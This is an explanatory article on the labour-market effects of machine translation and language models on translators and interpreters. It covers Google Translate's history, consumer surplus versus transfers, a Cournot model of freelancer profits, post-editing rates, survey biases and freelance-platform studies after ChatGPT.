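# Measuring who gains and who loses when AI commoditizes a skilled profession: the case of translation

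## Machine translation and the people it affects

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. It overlaps with the work of translators, who deal with writing, and interpreters, who deal with speech. Software now does much of what clients used to pay them for, in seconds and often for free. This change has been going on for about twenty years, longer than in almost any other skilled profession that AI has entered, so there is now a fair amount of evidence about who gained and who lost.

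### From hand-written rules to live speech

Researchers ran an early trial of machine translation on an IBM 701 computer in 1954, long before there was a market for it. Cold War interest in Russian scientific papers kept the field going until 1966, when the ALPAC report, an influential American review, questioned whether machine translation was feasible, and funding shrank. The Oxford professor Carl Benedikt Frey, who tells this history in an essay for the foundation Convoco, places the next milestone in 1997, when the website Babel Fish made machine translation available to ordinary internet users.

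When Google announced its statistical translation system on 28 April 2006, most commercial systems were based on rules and needed linguists to write their vocabularies and grammars. *Statistical machine translation live* (Och, 2006) describes a different method, in which a computer is fed billions of words of text, including human translations aligned with their originals, and statistical methods work out the correspondences. Google started with Chinese and Arabic. According to its *Breaking down the language barrier* (2012), one early version needed 40 hours and 1,000 machines to translate 1,000 sentences, but a year later the system could translate a sentence in less than a second.

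An Android app with voice input and translation of text messages followed in January 2010 (Google, 2011). By 2012 the website alone had more than 200 million users a month, and over 92 percent of its traffic came from outside the United States. Much of the best data on translators' jobs, however, is American.

In 2016 Google began replacing the statistical system with a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers tune on examples, starting with Chinese to English. Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* reported that the new system cut errors by 55 to 85 percent on several major language pairs, measured with the help of bilingual raters on sentences sampled from Wikipedia and news sites. Those sentences are clean and edited, so the gain on a contract or a chat message may well have been different. In 2017 Google used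 a new network design, the transformer, for translation. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, uses the same design. It is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can translate as well as do many other tasks.

In December 2025, Google put its Gemini language models into Translate's text service and launched a trial version of live speech translation through headphones (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). By April 2026, Google reported that Translate had a billion monthly users, supported almost 250 languages and translated about a trillion words a month (Yao, 2026, *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate*). Speech translation has advanced fastest since then. In June 2026, the video-meeting service Google Meet still handled only five languages, and Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live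 Translate* promised more than 70.

The newest speech model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, began rolling out on 2 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) compared it with its predecessor using Google's own test of 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs. The translated voice now starts after 1.83 seconds, down from 3.20, and an automated quality score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 out of 1. But the average delay between a spoken word and its translated counterpart grew from 4.00 to 4.81 seconds, which might bother two people negotiating but will hardly matter to someone listening to a lecture. For measuring the effect on jobs, release dates matter more than these delays. Interpreters have faced competition from free, continuous translation through ordinary headphones only since the end of 2025, so records that stop before then are little help in predicting how they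 will fare against it.

### What commoditization means, and why translation shows it well

Commoditization turns a skilled service into a cheap, interchangeable product that people buy mainly on price. A client who once chose a translator for her knowledge of Spanish property law starts comparing per-word quotes instead. Machine translation contributes to this partly by making translations more uniform. In *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025) relay the view that it standardises style and content, which makes translations easier to trade as commodities. They also cite a participant in an earlier study who compared the result to pre-cooked food that "always tastes the same".

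In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy Lee compared translators to taxi drivers. New York cab drivers once had to pass a geography test. Then phone apps gave turn-by-turn directions to anyone with a car, which made experienced drivers' knowledge less valuable. Passengers got cheaper and more plentiful rides, and some newcomers earned a part-time income. Lee expected translation software to lower both the barriers to entry and average pay in the same way.

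The parallel fits some parts of the market better than others. Barbara Leon, a legal translator whom Lee interviewed, said that there are 20 or 30 ways to put the legal concept of a trust into Spanish, and that ChatGPT would pick the word for confidence. The remark dates from 2023, and newer models handle context far better. Courts and government agencies may also require an expert's sign-off, however good the draft. Moorkens and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that the level of automation should match the value, risk and shelf life of the text, so a hospital's instructions to a patient need much more human care than an online review. They see the market polarising accordingly, with the lower-value end under threat and continuing demand for good translators at the top.

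This split makes averages misleading. If software takes over all the jobs that pay five cents a word and none of those that pay twenty, the average rate for human translation goes up. A survey of working translators would then record an improvement in the same year that many of their colleagues lost their income.

Still, few professions offer a better test. The tools arrived in waves with known dates, so researchers can look for a break in the data around 2010, 2016 or 2022. Many translators are freelancers, whose prices and workloads can change from month to month without dismissals. And one of the substitutes is free, so researchers can't measure the gains from what people spend.

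Free machine translation also makes official figures harder to interpret. In June 2026 Peng Tianyang, who heads the graduate translation school at Beijing International Studies University, cited an industry report that found the output of China's translation industry shrank in 2025. Technology alone delivered nearly 30 percent of companies' translation jobs, and about 40 percent combined a machine draft with post-editing, the paid work of correcting it. *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026) reported from Peng's talk that the official count leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Some of the apparent shrinkage may therefore be business that moved to firms outside the count.

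### The parties

Eight groups have something at stake, and they turn up in very different kinds of records.

| Group | What changes for them | Where the change might be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried translators and interpreters | Number of posts, pay, content of the working day | Employment and wage statistics |
| Freelancers | Number of jobs, rate per word, time per job | Platform records, rate surveys |
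| Agencies, which take orders from clients and pass them to translators | Cheaper production, and clients who expect a discount | Company accounts, industry surveys |
| Paying clients | Lower prices, faster delivery, more text worth translating | Invoices, trade data |
| People who would never have hired a translator | A service where they had none | Almost nowhere, unless researchers ask them |
| Workers in other jobs whose languages earned a premium | Weaker demand for that skill | Job advertisements, wages |
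| Technology firms | Users, data, advertising and subscription income | Accounts that seldom separate out translation |
| People who rely on a translation they cannot check | Access to information, with a risk of unnoticed error | Complaints, court and medical records |

If software halves the time a translation job takes, the agency can keep the saving, pass it to the client as a lower price, or leave some of it with the translator as higher hourly pay. Economists call the final division of a gain or cost its incidence, and it depends on bargaining power at least as much as on technology. Moorkens and colleagues describe platforms that unilaterally impose poorly paid post-editing on translators, which suggests that freelancers on those platforms have little power to keep the saving.

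Workers who use a second language, such as nurses, sales staff and call-centre agents, are easy to overlook because few of them call themselves translators. Frey's analysis of millions of American job advertisements indicates that demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills slowed in regions that adopted machine translation heavily, with milder declines in IT and engineering.

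Technology firms earn little directly from free translation services. Moorkens and colleagues see Google Translate as a way to raise advertising revenue, strengthen network effects and perhaps collect training data. They also relay a warning that the large providers could withdraw their tools or start charging for them at any time. Engineers trained these systems partly on translators' past work. Many researchers think translators should have some rights in that material, but according to Moorkens and colleagues, nobody has tested the question in law.

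Some people depend on a translation they cannot judge, such as a patient reading a consent form or a suspect in a police interview. In the Finnish article *Mihin kääntäjiä ja tulkkeja enää tarvitaan tekoälyn aikakaudella?* (roughly, "What are translators and interpreters still needed for in the age of AI?"), respondents from public language services and professional associations worried about citizens' rights and about trust in communication. Many of them have a professional interest in the answer, but the difficulty they point to is real. The people who most need a translation are the least able to spot its mistakes, so they may be counted as satisfied customers even when it is wrong.

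The table leaves out people who would have become translators and now won't, because no records of them exist. A student who picks another subject is not counted as a job loss. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the best-known translation schools in the world, announced in 2025 that it would close its in-person graduate programmes in the summer of 2027, and many observers blamed AI.

### Compared with what?

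Any claim that machine translation caused a loss or a gain implicitly depends on a comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the technology. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual, so they have to estimate it.

Lee, using data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that the number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose from 58,400 in 2010 to 69,400 in 2021. Frey, using data from nearly 700 American cities, estimated that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without the spread of machine translation. Both can be right, because immigration, trade and the growth of the internet were raising demand for translation throughout, so the profession could grow even if machine translation slowed its growth. Lee's count shows whether there are more translators, but measuring the effect of the software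 requires an estimate like Frey's, which is only as reliable as its assumptions about what would have happened without machine translation.

A common way to estimate what would have happened without translation software is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Suppose two cities have 200 translators each. In City A, many people use translation software, and the number of translators grows to 210. In City B, hardly anybody uses it, and the number grows to 230. City B's growth suggests that City A would have added 30 translators without the software. It added only 10, so the estimated effect of the software is 10 − 30 = −20 translators.

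The subtraction is valid if the two cities would have grown alike without the software. Researchers usually check whether they grew alike in earlier years, which helps but isn't proof, since City B might have had a hospital boom unrelated to translation. Another problem is that hardly anyone is unaffected by translation software. Google released the same tool everywhere, and a translator in City B may sell to clients in City A over the internet. The comparison understates the damage if her work shrinks too, and overstates it if she picks up clients whom City A's translators have lost, because her gain is counted as normal growth. Frey's estimate uses a similar comparison, between places with more and less interest in Google Translate, and faces the same problems.

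### Transfers and net gains

The basic measure of users' gains is consumer surplus, which is the most a user would pay for something minus what they actually pay. A traveller who would have paid $3 to understand a train notice, but translates it for free on her phone, has a surplus of $3. Sales figures don't include this surplus because no sale takes place.

A worked example shows how surplus relates to translators' losses. Suppose a company buys 1 million words of translation a year at $0.12 a word, for $120,000. The price then falls to $0.04, and the company buys 3 million words because more documents are now worth translating.

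The company now pays $40,000 for the original million words, a saving of $80,000. It was already getting these translations, so it is no better informed than before. The saving comes largely out of the revenue of the agency and its translators, and to that extent it is a transfer from them to the company.

The 2 million extra words are another matter, because nobody translated them before. They weren't worth $0.12 to the company, or it would have bought them at the old price, and they are worth at least $0.04, or it wouldn't buy them now. If their value falls evenly from the higher figure to the lower, the average surplus is half of the $0.08 gap, and the total is

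½ × 2,000,000 × ($0.12 − $0.04) = $80,000.

This $80,000 is new surplus, with no matching loss to suppliers. The company is $160,000 better off, but only half of that is a net gain. Reporting the whole sum as the benefit of cheap translation would count the translators' lost revenue as a gain to society.

The estimate assumes that value falls evenly across the extra text, which may overstate or understate the new surplus depending on the documents. If nearly all the extra text were worth little more than four cents a word, the new surplus would be close to zero; if nearly all of it were worth almost twelve, the surplus would be close to $160,000. Calling the client's saving on the old million words a "transfer" can also overstate the translator's loss. If software cuts the hours those words take and she can sell the freed hours elsewhere at her old rate, part of the saving comes from labour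 that is no longer needed, and she loses less than the client gains. How much she loses depends on how easily she finds other work.

The company still spends $120,000, now on 3 million words at $0.04 each, so industry revenue would look stable. But if a translator used to manage 500 words an hour, she earned $60 an hour under the old contract. If she now manages 1,000 words an hour by correcting a machine's draft, she earns $40 an hour and would have to work 3,000 hours instead of 2,000 for the same money. If the company runs the extra 2 million words through software alone, she gets only the original million and her income from this client drops to $40,000.

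Free machine translation also benefits people who never hired translators. A family willing to pay at most a cent a word to translate letters from relatives abroad bought nothing at $0.12 a word and would still buy nothing at $0.04. At a price of zero, it translates every letter. Because the family never paid a translator, none of its surplus is a transfer from translators. Arle Lommel, an analyst at the language-industry research firm CSA, told Lee that for many uses the alternative to imperfect translation is no translation.

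## How better tools change translators' rates and work

A translator is better off if software lets her finish a job in half the time for the same fee, but worse off if her client runs the same software himself and stops sending her jobs. Both happen as the tools improve, and her income depends on which happens faster.

### A helper that turns into a rival

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) used a Cournot model to try to explain why ChatGPT's release reduced freelance translators' work on a large online platform but increased web developers' work. In this standard market model, each seller decides how much to sell, and the price depends on the total.

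A version with two identical freelancers shows how it works. Let the price of a job be P = S − Q, where S is the most that any client would pay and Q is the number of jobs the two sell between them. Each job costs a freelancer k in time and effort. If one sells q₁ jobs and the other q₂, the first one's profit is

(S − q₁ − q₂ − k) × q₁,

which is largest when q₁ = (S − k − q₂) / 2. The other freelancer faces the same sum, so both end up selling (S − k) / 3 jobs. The price exceeds the cost of a job by that same amount, so

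profit per freelancer = ((S − k) / 3)².

Better software lowers k, because drafting takes less time. It also lowers S, because some clients settle for machine translation. The effect on freelancers depends on how the gap between S and k changes.

| | No software | Software mostly helps | Software mostly replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most a client would pay, S | 10 | 9.5 | 6 |
| Cost of a job, k | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
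| Jobs per freelancer | 2 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Price of a job | 6 | 4.83 | 3.33 |
| Revenue per freelancer | 12 | 11.28 | 4.44 |
| Profit per freelancer | 4 | 5.44 | 1.78 |

In the middle column, the software cuts the freelancer's cost per job by 1.5 and lowers what clients will pay by only 0.5, so her profit rises. In the last column, what clients will pay has fallen much more than her costs.

The price falls at both steps, and revenue falls slightly at the first, even though that step benefits the freelancers. A falling rate per word is therefore poor evidence that software has started to hurt translators, since the rate would also fall while software was helping them. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to know how many hours the work takes.

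The full model has n freelancers and a measure of AI progress, a, which is the share of a job's tasks that software can complete. A job then costs (1 − a)c, where c is the cost without any software, and the price is S(a) − b × (total jobs), where b sets how quickly the price drops as freelancers sell more. Each freelancer's profit works out as

(S(a) − (1 − a)c)² / (b(n + 1)²).

A small improvement in the software saves the freelancer c per unit of progress and reduces what clients will pay by the slope of S. Profit rises as long as the saving is larger than the reduction, and peaks at the level a* where the two are equal, S′(a*) + c = 0. Qiao and colleagues call a* the inflection point, although mathematically it is a maximum. Past a*, every improvement reduces the freelancers' number of jobs, revenue and profit.

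This single peak depends on the assumption that clients leave human freelancers slowly at first and faster later. Qiao and colleagues expect this because satisfied users recommend the software, good practice spreads, and firms build specialised tools once a technology is good enough. But S could conceivably fall steeply and then level off, if the clients most willing to switch left early and the rest insisted on a human signature, as some courts do. Translators would then lose out at first, and later improvements in the software would help those who remained.

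The model also assumes a fixed number of freelancers. Suppose the higher profits in the middle column attract a third freelancer. Profit per freelancer becomes (7/4)², or 3.06, less than the 4 each earned before the software arrived. So in a profession that is easy to enter, the phase in which software helps freelancers might be short, or might never show up in anyone's income. Translation has few formal barriers to entry outside sworn and certified work.

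### Which part of the job the software takes

How easily newcomers can enter may depend on the software. Qiao and colleagues count the tasks a machine can do, but Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the important question is which tasks those are. Every occupation mixes work that takes training with work that almost anyone could do, and the expert part supports the wage because it keeps untrained people out. If software takes over the simple part, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If software takes over the expert part, more people can do what is left, so pay falls and employment rises.

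The main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks in the United States. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs, but accounting clerks kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the more demanding work and kept the counting and stocking. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay after inflation rose from about $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

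Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They scored how specialised each task was by the vocabulary of its official description, assuming that rare words tied to a single field indicate expert work. Then they compared the tasks listed in 1977 with those listed in 2018.

Translators look more like the inventory clerks. In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, says that correcting machine drafts "loses all the parts that I love about it". Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse such work and that less skilled people are stepping in. Qiao and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that experienced translators seemed more likely to leave the platform than less experienced ones.

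But if software had removed only the expert tasks, the number of people earning a living from translation should be growing, and platform records and American job counts from recent years both suggest it is falling. Autor and Thompson's framework can account for this because it measures the number of tasks separately from their difficulty, and occupations that lose tasks shrink. Translation may have lost both tasks and expertise. Their theory also assumes that people in the occupation must still do whatever the machine can't, which isn't true when a client publishes a raw machine translation without correcting its mistakes.

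It is also unclear whether post-editing takes less expertise. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a machine's Chinese against the English is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". He has an interest in saying so, but errors are harder to notice in fluent sentences than in clumsy ones. If he is right, one possible explanation for the lower pay is that many clients can't tell careful checking from a quick skim, so agencies can give the job to less skilled people even though doing it well takes as much knowledge as before. Another comes from research that Rajpal (2026) cites in *From Producing to Validating*, in which people paid less for AI-assisted work of the same quality because they assumed it had taken less effort.

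The accounting clerks may be the better comparison at the top of the market. A legal translator who lets software handle the standard clauses can spend her day on the disputed ones. There might then be fewer such translators, earning more. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators how they planned to sustain their careers in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026), specialising and extra training were among the most popular answers. But in ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), both freelancers and agencies reported less specialisation than a year earlier.

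### Post-editing and the hourly wage

Agencies usually pay translators by the word, which made sense when everyone's speed was roughly known. Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine draft, makes speed harder to predict. A translator who writes 300 words an hour at $0.12 a word earns $36 an hour. If the agency pays her $0.06 a word to post-edit, she has to edit 600 words an hour to earn the same. At 450 words an hour she earns $27, and at 800 she earns $48, a third more than before.

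A Spanish, English and Estonian translator told the Financial Times that agencies in her field cut word rates by about 50 percent when they introduced post-editing. After a 50 percent cut, a translator earns as much per hour as before only if the same text takes half as long.

Rates for subtitles fell further. Čermoch said that one big agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and now offers $1.50, so a 45-minute episode that once paid $225 now pays $67.50. To earn the same hourly income at the new rate, he would have to work 3.3 times as fast, whatever his starting speed. For example, if an episode used to take him seven and a half hours, he earned $30 an hour and would now have to finish in two and a quarter hours. Watching the episode once at normal speed would take a third of that time. These rates are one translator's figures for one agency.

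The best test of whether translators can work that much faster would time the same people on comparable texts with and without a machine draft, counting the time spent checking as well as typing. The rate surveys give only indirect evidence. Some agencies pay by the word and others by the hour, and dividing the hourly rate by the per-word rate gives the speed at which the two would pay the same. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) reports Belgian agency rates that allow this calculation. The number of translators behind each average is in brackets.

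| Service | Average per word | Average per hour | Speed at which they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | €0.10 (90) | €35.40 (5) | about 350 words an hour |
| Post-editing | €0.06 (40) | €33.04 (7) | about 550 words an hour |
| Revising a human translation | €0.03 (31) | €37.94 (38) | about 1,250 words an hour |

Hourly pay is nearly the same for all three services, which suggests that agencies aim for around €35 an hour when they set word rates and assume that post-editing is about one and a half times as fast as translating. The evidence is weak because the averages come from different translators, and only five people reported hourly rates for translation and seven for post-editing. Still, a translator who post-edits fewer than 550 words an hour would earn less per hour from the average post-editing job than from the average hourly contract.

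Agencies also pay less for sentences that resemble ones in the client's earlier translations. In Belgium they applied such discounts in 72 percent of word-priced translation arrangements and 81 percent of post-editing ones, so translators often receive less than the quoted rate. Understandably, 59 of the 81 Belgian translators who named the most suitable way to price post-editing chose an hourly rate, but agencies paid by the word in 63 of 79 cases. Swiss translators, who mostly do post-editing for direct clients, charged by the hour in 44 of 62 cases.

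The effect on a translator's income also depends on whether she or the agency runs the software. According to ELIS Research, 69 percent of freelancers in the 2025 survey used machine translation on their own initiative, up from 58 percent in the 2024 edition, while the share of projects that arrived with a machine draft stayed at 24 percent. When the agency makes the draft, it also sets the discount. A translator who makes her own draft, and whose client doesn't ask for a discount, keeps the time she saves. In the Cournot model, she has a lower k and an unchanged price, which is about the best position a freelancer can be in. This probably won't last once clients know that everyone works this way.

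The practice has reached book publishing, where the romance publisher Harlequin France has switched to AI translation with post-editors. Cheap paperbacks are an obvious candidate under the rule of thumb that the degree of automation should depend on a text's value, risk and shelf life, since a translation error in one is unlikely to harm anyone. But readers also buy novels for their style, which a post-editor on a tight schedule has little time to improve.

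Post-editing may itself be temporary. The Financial Times heard that more companies are dropping the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's output. Rajpal describes this as a trap for freelancers, who spend years repairing machine drafts, lose practice in writing their own, and then find that the repair work has been automated too.

### What translators report about rates and income

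ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2024*, with answers from 919 freelancers in 49 countries, was the first edition since the survey began in 2013 to record an overall decline in both prices and activity among them. The following edition dates the start of the price fall to 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. This timing fits a market that has just passed its inflection point. It fits less well with Frey's estimate that machine translation was already slowing job growth in the 2010s, unless the early losses fell mainly on people who never became translators and so were not surveyed.

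By the 2025 edition, which had 654 freelance respondents, only 57 percent said they earned enough from freelancing, fewer than half considered it viable in the long term, and 23 percent were thinking of quitting. Interpreters were doing better than translators, though interpreters' satisfaction had fallen too.

The survey gives better evidence of how many people are losing than of how much they are losing. Most of its market figures are scores between −2 and +2, built from answers such as "decrease" and "strong decrease". Freelancers' activity in 2024 scored −0.31, which can't be turned into a percentage of income. Agencies did give some amounts. Half reported lower revenue, with an average drop of 19 percent, and 18 percent reported higher revenue, with an average gain of 16 percent.

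Agencies in the ELIS survey felt less profitable, but they reported a stable gross margin of 38 percent on translation. At that margin, an agency pays out about 62 cents of every euro it charges. If its price drops by a fifth and the margin holds, its payments for the work also drop by a fifth. The respondents are mainly small and medium-sized firms, so this may not be true of the large agencies that freelancers complain about most.

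Another European survey from 2024 had much more positive results. About 70 percent of the 600 respondents to a European Language Council questionnaire, whose results Girletti and Lefer summarise, said that their rates had risen or stayed the same. The two surveys may not conflict. If 15 percent of translators raise their rates, 55 percent keep them and 30 percent cut them, 70 percent will report rates that rose or stayed the same, but rates can still fall overall. Unchanged rates also lose value to inflation. After 20 percent inflation, €0.10 a word is worth what €0.083 was before.

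Girletti and Lefer's own survey is more useful for rates because they asked for actual amounts, separately for translation, revision and post-editing. They collected 176 valid responses in Belgium in the summer of 2024 and 194 in Switzerland the following autumn and winter. Belgian freelancers charged an average of €0.12 a word to direct clients and €0.10 to agencies. In Switzerland the averages were €0.27 and €0.17. Satisfaction with income was also higher in Switzerland, where 60 percent were satisfied and 27 percent dissatisfied, compared with 38 percent and 49 percent in Belgium.

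Some groups in the survey are very small. Only six Swiss translators reported a word rate for post-editing for agencies. Their average was €0.24, higher than the €0.17 average for translating from scratch, but one of the six reported €0.94 a word, which pulled up the average. The median, the middle value when the rates are put in order, was €0.10. A survey taken once also can't measure a fall in rates. Girletti and Lefer's respondents described declining income and workloads, often blaming AI, but nobody had recorded the same people's rates in an earlier year such as 2019.

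A later study by the same two researchers covers a third country, France. As Bowker and Rodrigues describe it, some French translators remain moderately optimistic, while others dislike post-editing, especially when agencies impose it at lower rates. An earlier French survey, from 2022, found that 57 percent of respondents refused post-editing, and that it made up about a fifth of the business of those who accepted it. In a 2025 British survey, post-editing averaged 23.5 percent of respondents' work, and those who did more of it tended to consider their pay less fair. Post-editing may cause this dissatisfaction, or translators with few other options may have to accept more of it.

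Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed translators in Quebec in November and December 2025, with help from the province's professional association. Translators generally agreed that their work was moving towards post-editing, and many had lost work to AI tools. But 44 percent had mixed feelings about AI in the profession, more than felt positive and more than felt negative. Of the 197 people who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were considering it, 52.8 percent were not, and the rest were undecided.

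The Society of Authors, a British union for writers and literary translators, surveyed its field in 2024. According to *Most Profitable Languages for Translators in 2026*, an article by the translation agency BeTranslated, 36 percent of translators had already lost work to AI and 43 percent reported a drop in income. Someone who lost one short job counts the same in that 36 percent as someone who lost every client.

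### Who answers and who has already left

All of these surveys rely on volunteers. In Quebec the association invited about 2,750 members, of whom 499 started the questionnaire and 175 finished it. About 58 people said they were thinking of leaving. The true share surely lies between 2 percent, if no other member was, and 95 percent, if every member who didn't answer was. Estimating it at 29 percent assumes that those who answered resemble those who didn't.

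Survey respondents may not resemble translators as a whole, and the possible biases run in opposite directions. Bowker and Rodrigues point out that translators who feel threatened by AI may be more motivated to respond, which would make the results too gloomy. But most respondents belong to professional associations: 68 percent in Belgium, 64 percent in Switzerland and 70 percent of the freelancers in the 2025 ELIS survey. Girletti and Lefer note that members tend to charge more or to be more satisfied than non-members, so the reported rates are probably too high. ELIS Research warns that its data reflect opinions and the general mood of the market.

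Small groups within a survey can also produce large swings. Among the newest freelancers in the ELIS survey, the share who saw a sustainable future in the work fell from 69 percent to 41 percent in a year. These newcomers made up 3 percent of the 2025 sample, or about 20 people.

The hardest bias to correct in rate surveys comes from translators who have quit, because they no longer appear on mailing lists of working translators. If five translators charge €0.12 a word and five charge €0.06, the average is €0.09. If clients then cut every rate by 10 percent and three of the cheaper translators quit, the average among the remaining seven is €0.093, so a survey would show a small rise even though every rate fell. If three of the more expensive translators quit instead, the average is €0.069, and the survey would show a fall of 23 percent.

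Accounts of experienced translators refusing post-editing suggest that the second case may be common, at least in parts of the market. If so, surveys of average rates could overstate the cut that any one translator has taken and leave out the people who lost most.

Following the same translators over time captures those who leave the profession. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026) describes a study of Thailand's streaming industry in which a researcher interviewed a dozen freelance subtitlers every six months between 2017 and 2019. Machine translation arrived, rates fell, and some experienced subtitlers left the industry. Twelve people are too few to estimate an average loss, but a questionnaire sent to working subtitlers in 2019 would have missed those who had left.

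## What freelance platform records show

Translators who quit drop out of surveys, but freelance platforms, the websites where clients post jobs and freelancers bid for them, keep a record of everyone who has worked there. Each record lists the title, price, dates and client rating of every job, so researchers can follow thousands of translators month by month, even through months when they earned nothing. Job postings also list the skills and level of experience clients wanted, the expected length of the job and sometimes a budget.

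People on a platform don't choose when Google or OpenAI releases a new system, so researchers can treat a release as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some workers and largely spares others, and estimate its effect with difference-in-differences. ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is harder to study this way because interest rates were rising fast and the pandemic boom in remote work was fading, and both may have affected some kinds of freelance work more than others.

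### Google's neural system

In *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal used jobs on one large platform to study the releases of Google's neural translation system (with jobs from 2016 and 2017) and ChatGPT (with jobs from 2022 and 2023). According to *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, an early summary of the project, Google's system covered only some languages, and the number of translation jobs in those languages dropped considerably.

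This study has a better comparison group than most later ones. Translators of covered and uncovered languages do the same kind of work on the same site, so a recession or a change in the platform's fees should affect them about equally. But the languages Google chose first were probably the popular ones, and those markets may have been changing for other reasons.

Yilmaz and colleagues also separated regular translation from transcreation, which means rewriting something like an advertising slogan so that it works in another culture. Google's system cut demand for regular translation but had no detectable effect on transcreation. ChatGPT cut demand for both, and by much more.

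Their earlier working paper, *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, had suggested that creative work was still safer after ChatGPT, but its data for that period came from questions and answers on the Stack Exchange forums, not paid jobs. When the researchers looked at paid jobs, creative work no longer had an advantage. A translator who moved into advertising in 2018 to escape Google's system would have had about four years before software affected that market too.

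### The first year of ChatGPT

The most detailed figures on translators come from Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the journal version of the study that supplied the Cournot model. They collected the work histories of 7,181 translators on a platform that operates in more than 180 countries. They matched translators active before ChatGPT with construction designers who had similar experience, prices and ratings, leaving 2,276 people across both groups. The comparison covers May to October 2022 and January to October 2023.

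Relative to the construction designers, translators got 9.0 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less. By the same method, web developers got 6.4 percent more jobs and earned 66.5 percent more. The drop in translators' jobs widened from about 7 percent in January 2023 to about 12 percent in October, so by the end of the data it was larger than the 9.0 percent average.

The estimated fall in earnings depends a lot on the method. It shrank to 24 percent when Qiao and colleagues allowed each market its own time trend, and to 15 percent when they built the comparison group as a weighted mix of workers. Jobs fell by 5 to 9 percent in all three versions.

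The check on earlier trends is also weaker for earnings than for jobs. Before ChatGPT, the gap in jobs between the two groups barely moved, but the gap in earnings swung widely. It differed from its October 2022 level by as much in June 2022 as in January 2023, in the opposite direction. None of the swings before the release was statistically significant, but with data this noisy, a fairly large existing trend could go unnoticed.

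Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, counted job postings instead of completed work. They sorted more than 3 million postings, running to the summer of 2023, into 116 groups by the skills that clients listed. With help from the language model GPT-4o, they judged that a layperson could use ChatGPT to do the job about as well as an expert in 12 groups, that it would at least halve an expert's time in 59, and that it would make little difference in the other 45.

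Postings in the 12 replaceable groups fell by 24 percent relative to the 45 unaffected ones. Postings for translation between Western European languages fell by 23 percent. Those for Arabic and Hebrew held up better, which is consistent with language models performing better in Western languages. Teutloff and colleagues advise caution with figures for individual groups because some were already drifting before the release.

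The 24 percent is the gap between the replaceable groups and the unaffected groups, where postings rose by 17 percent. The paper subtracts 17 from 24 and puts the actual fall in replaceable work at 7 percent, but the two percentages have different bases. Multiplying gives 1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89, a fall of about 11 percent. The rest of the gap is growth that the replaceable groups missed.

Almost all of the decline was in jobs that clients expected to take three weeks or less. Applicants per posting rose by about 22 percent, mainly because a similar number of applicants competed for fewer postings. Client budgets fell by an estimated 12 percent, with a margin of error running from a 24 percent fall to a very slight rise. Teutloff and colleagues conclude that clients kept their budgets the same, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise reports that translators'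 earnings fell without significant price changes. But the lower prices that the Cournot model predicts are also well within the margin of error.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used 1.6 million jobs posted between September 2021 and August 2023. They divided the platform into 1,082 small markets and compared the 917 whose work is closest to what language models do with the other 165. The 917 include a lot of programming as well as writing and translation. Relative to the other 165, their postings fell by about 20 percent and the total value of completed work by about 27 percent. They report 22.1 and 31.5 percent because they read the regression coefficients directly as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. Bids fell less than postings did, so each job attracted about 15 percent more bids.

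In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent relative to manual-intensive ones. According to The Decoder, postings for copywriters fell by over 30 percent.

| Study | Work affected | Comparison group | Change in jobs or postings | Change in money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Translation | Construction design | −9% | Earnings −30% |
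| Teutloff and colleagues | Western European translation | 45 groups judged unaffected | −23% | Budgets: no clear change across all replaceable work |
| Liu and colleagues | Markets close to language models' abilities | Markets further from them | −20% | Value of work −27% |
| *Who Is AI Replacing?* | Writing and coding | Manual-intensive work | −21% | Not compared here |

The jobs column mixes two measures, because Qiao and colleagues counted jobs that particular translators got, while the other three studies counted jobs that clients posted. Postings can fall sharply while established translators lose only some of their jobs, if newcomers and occasional workers account for the rest of the decline.

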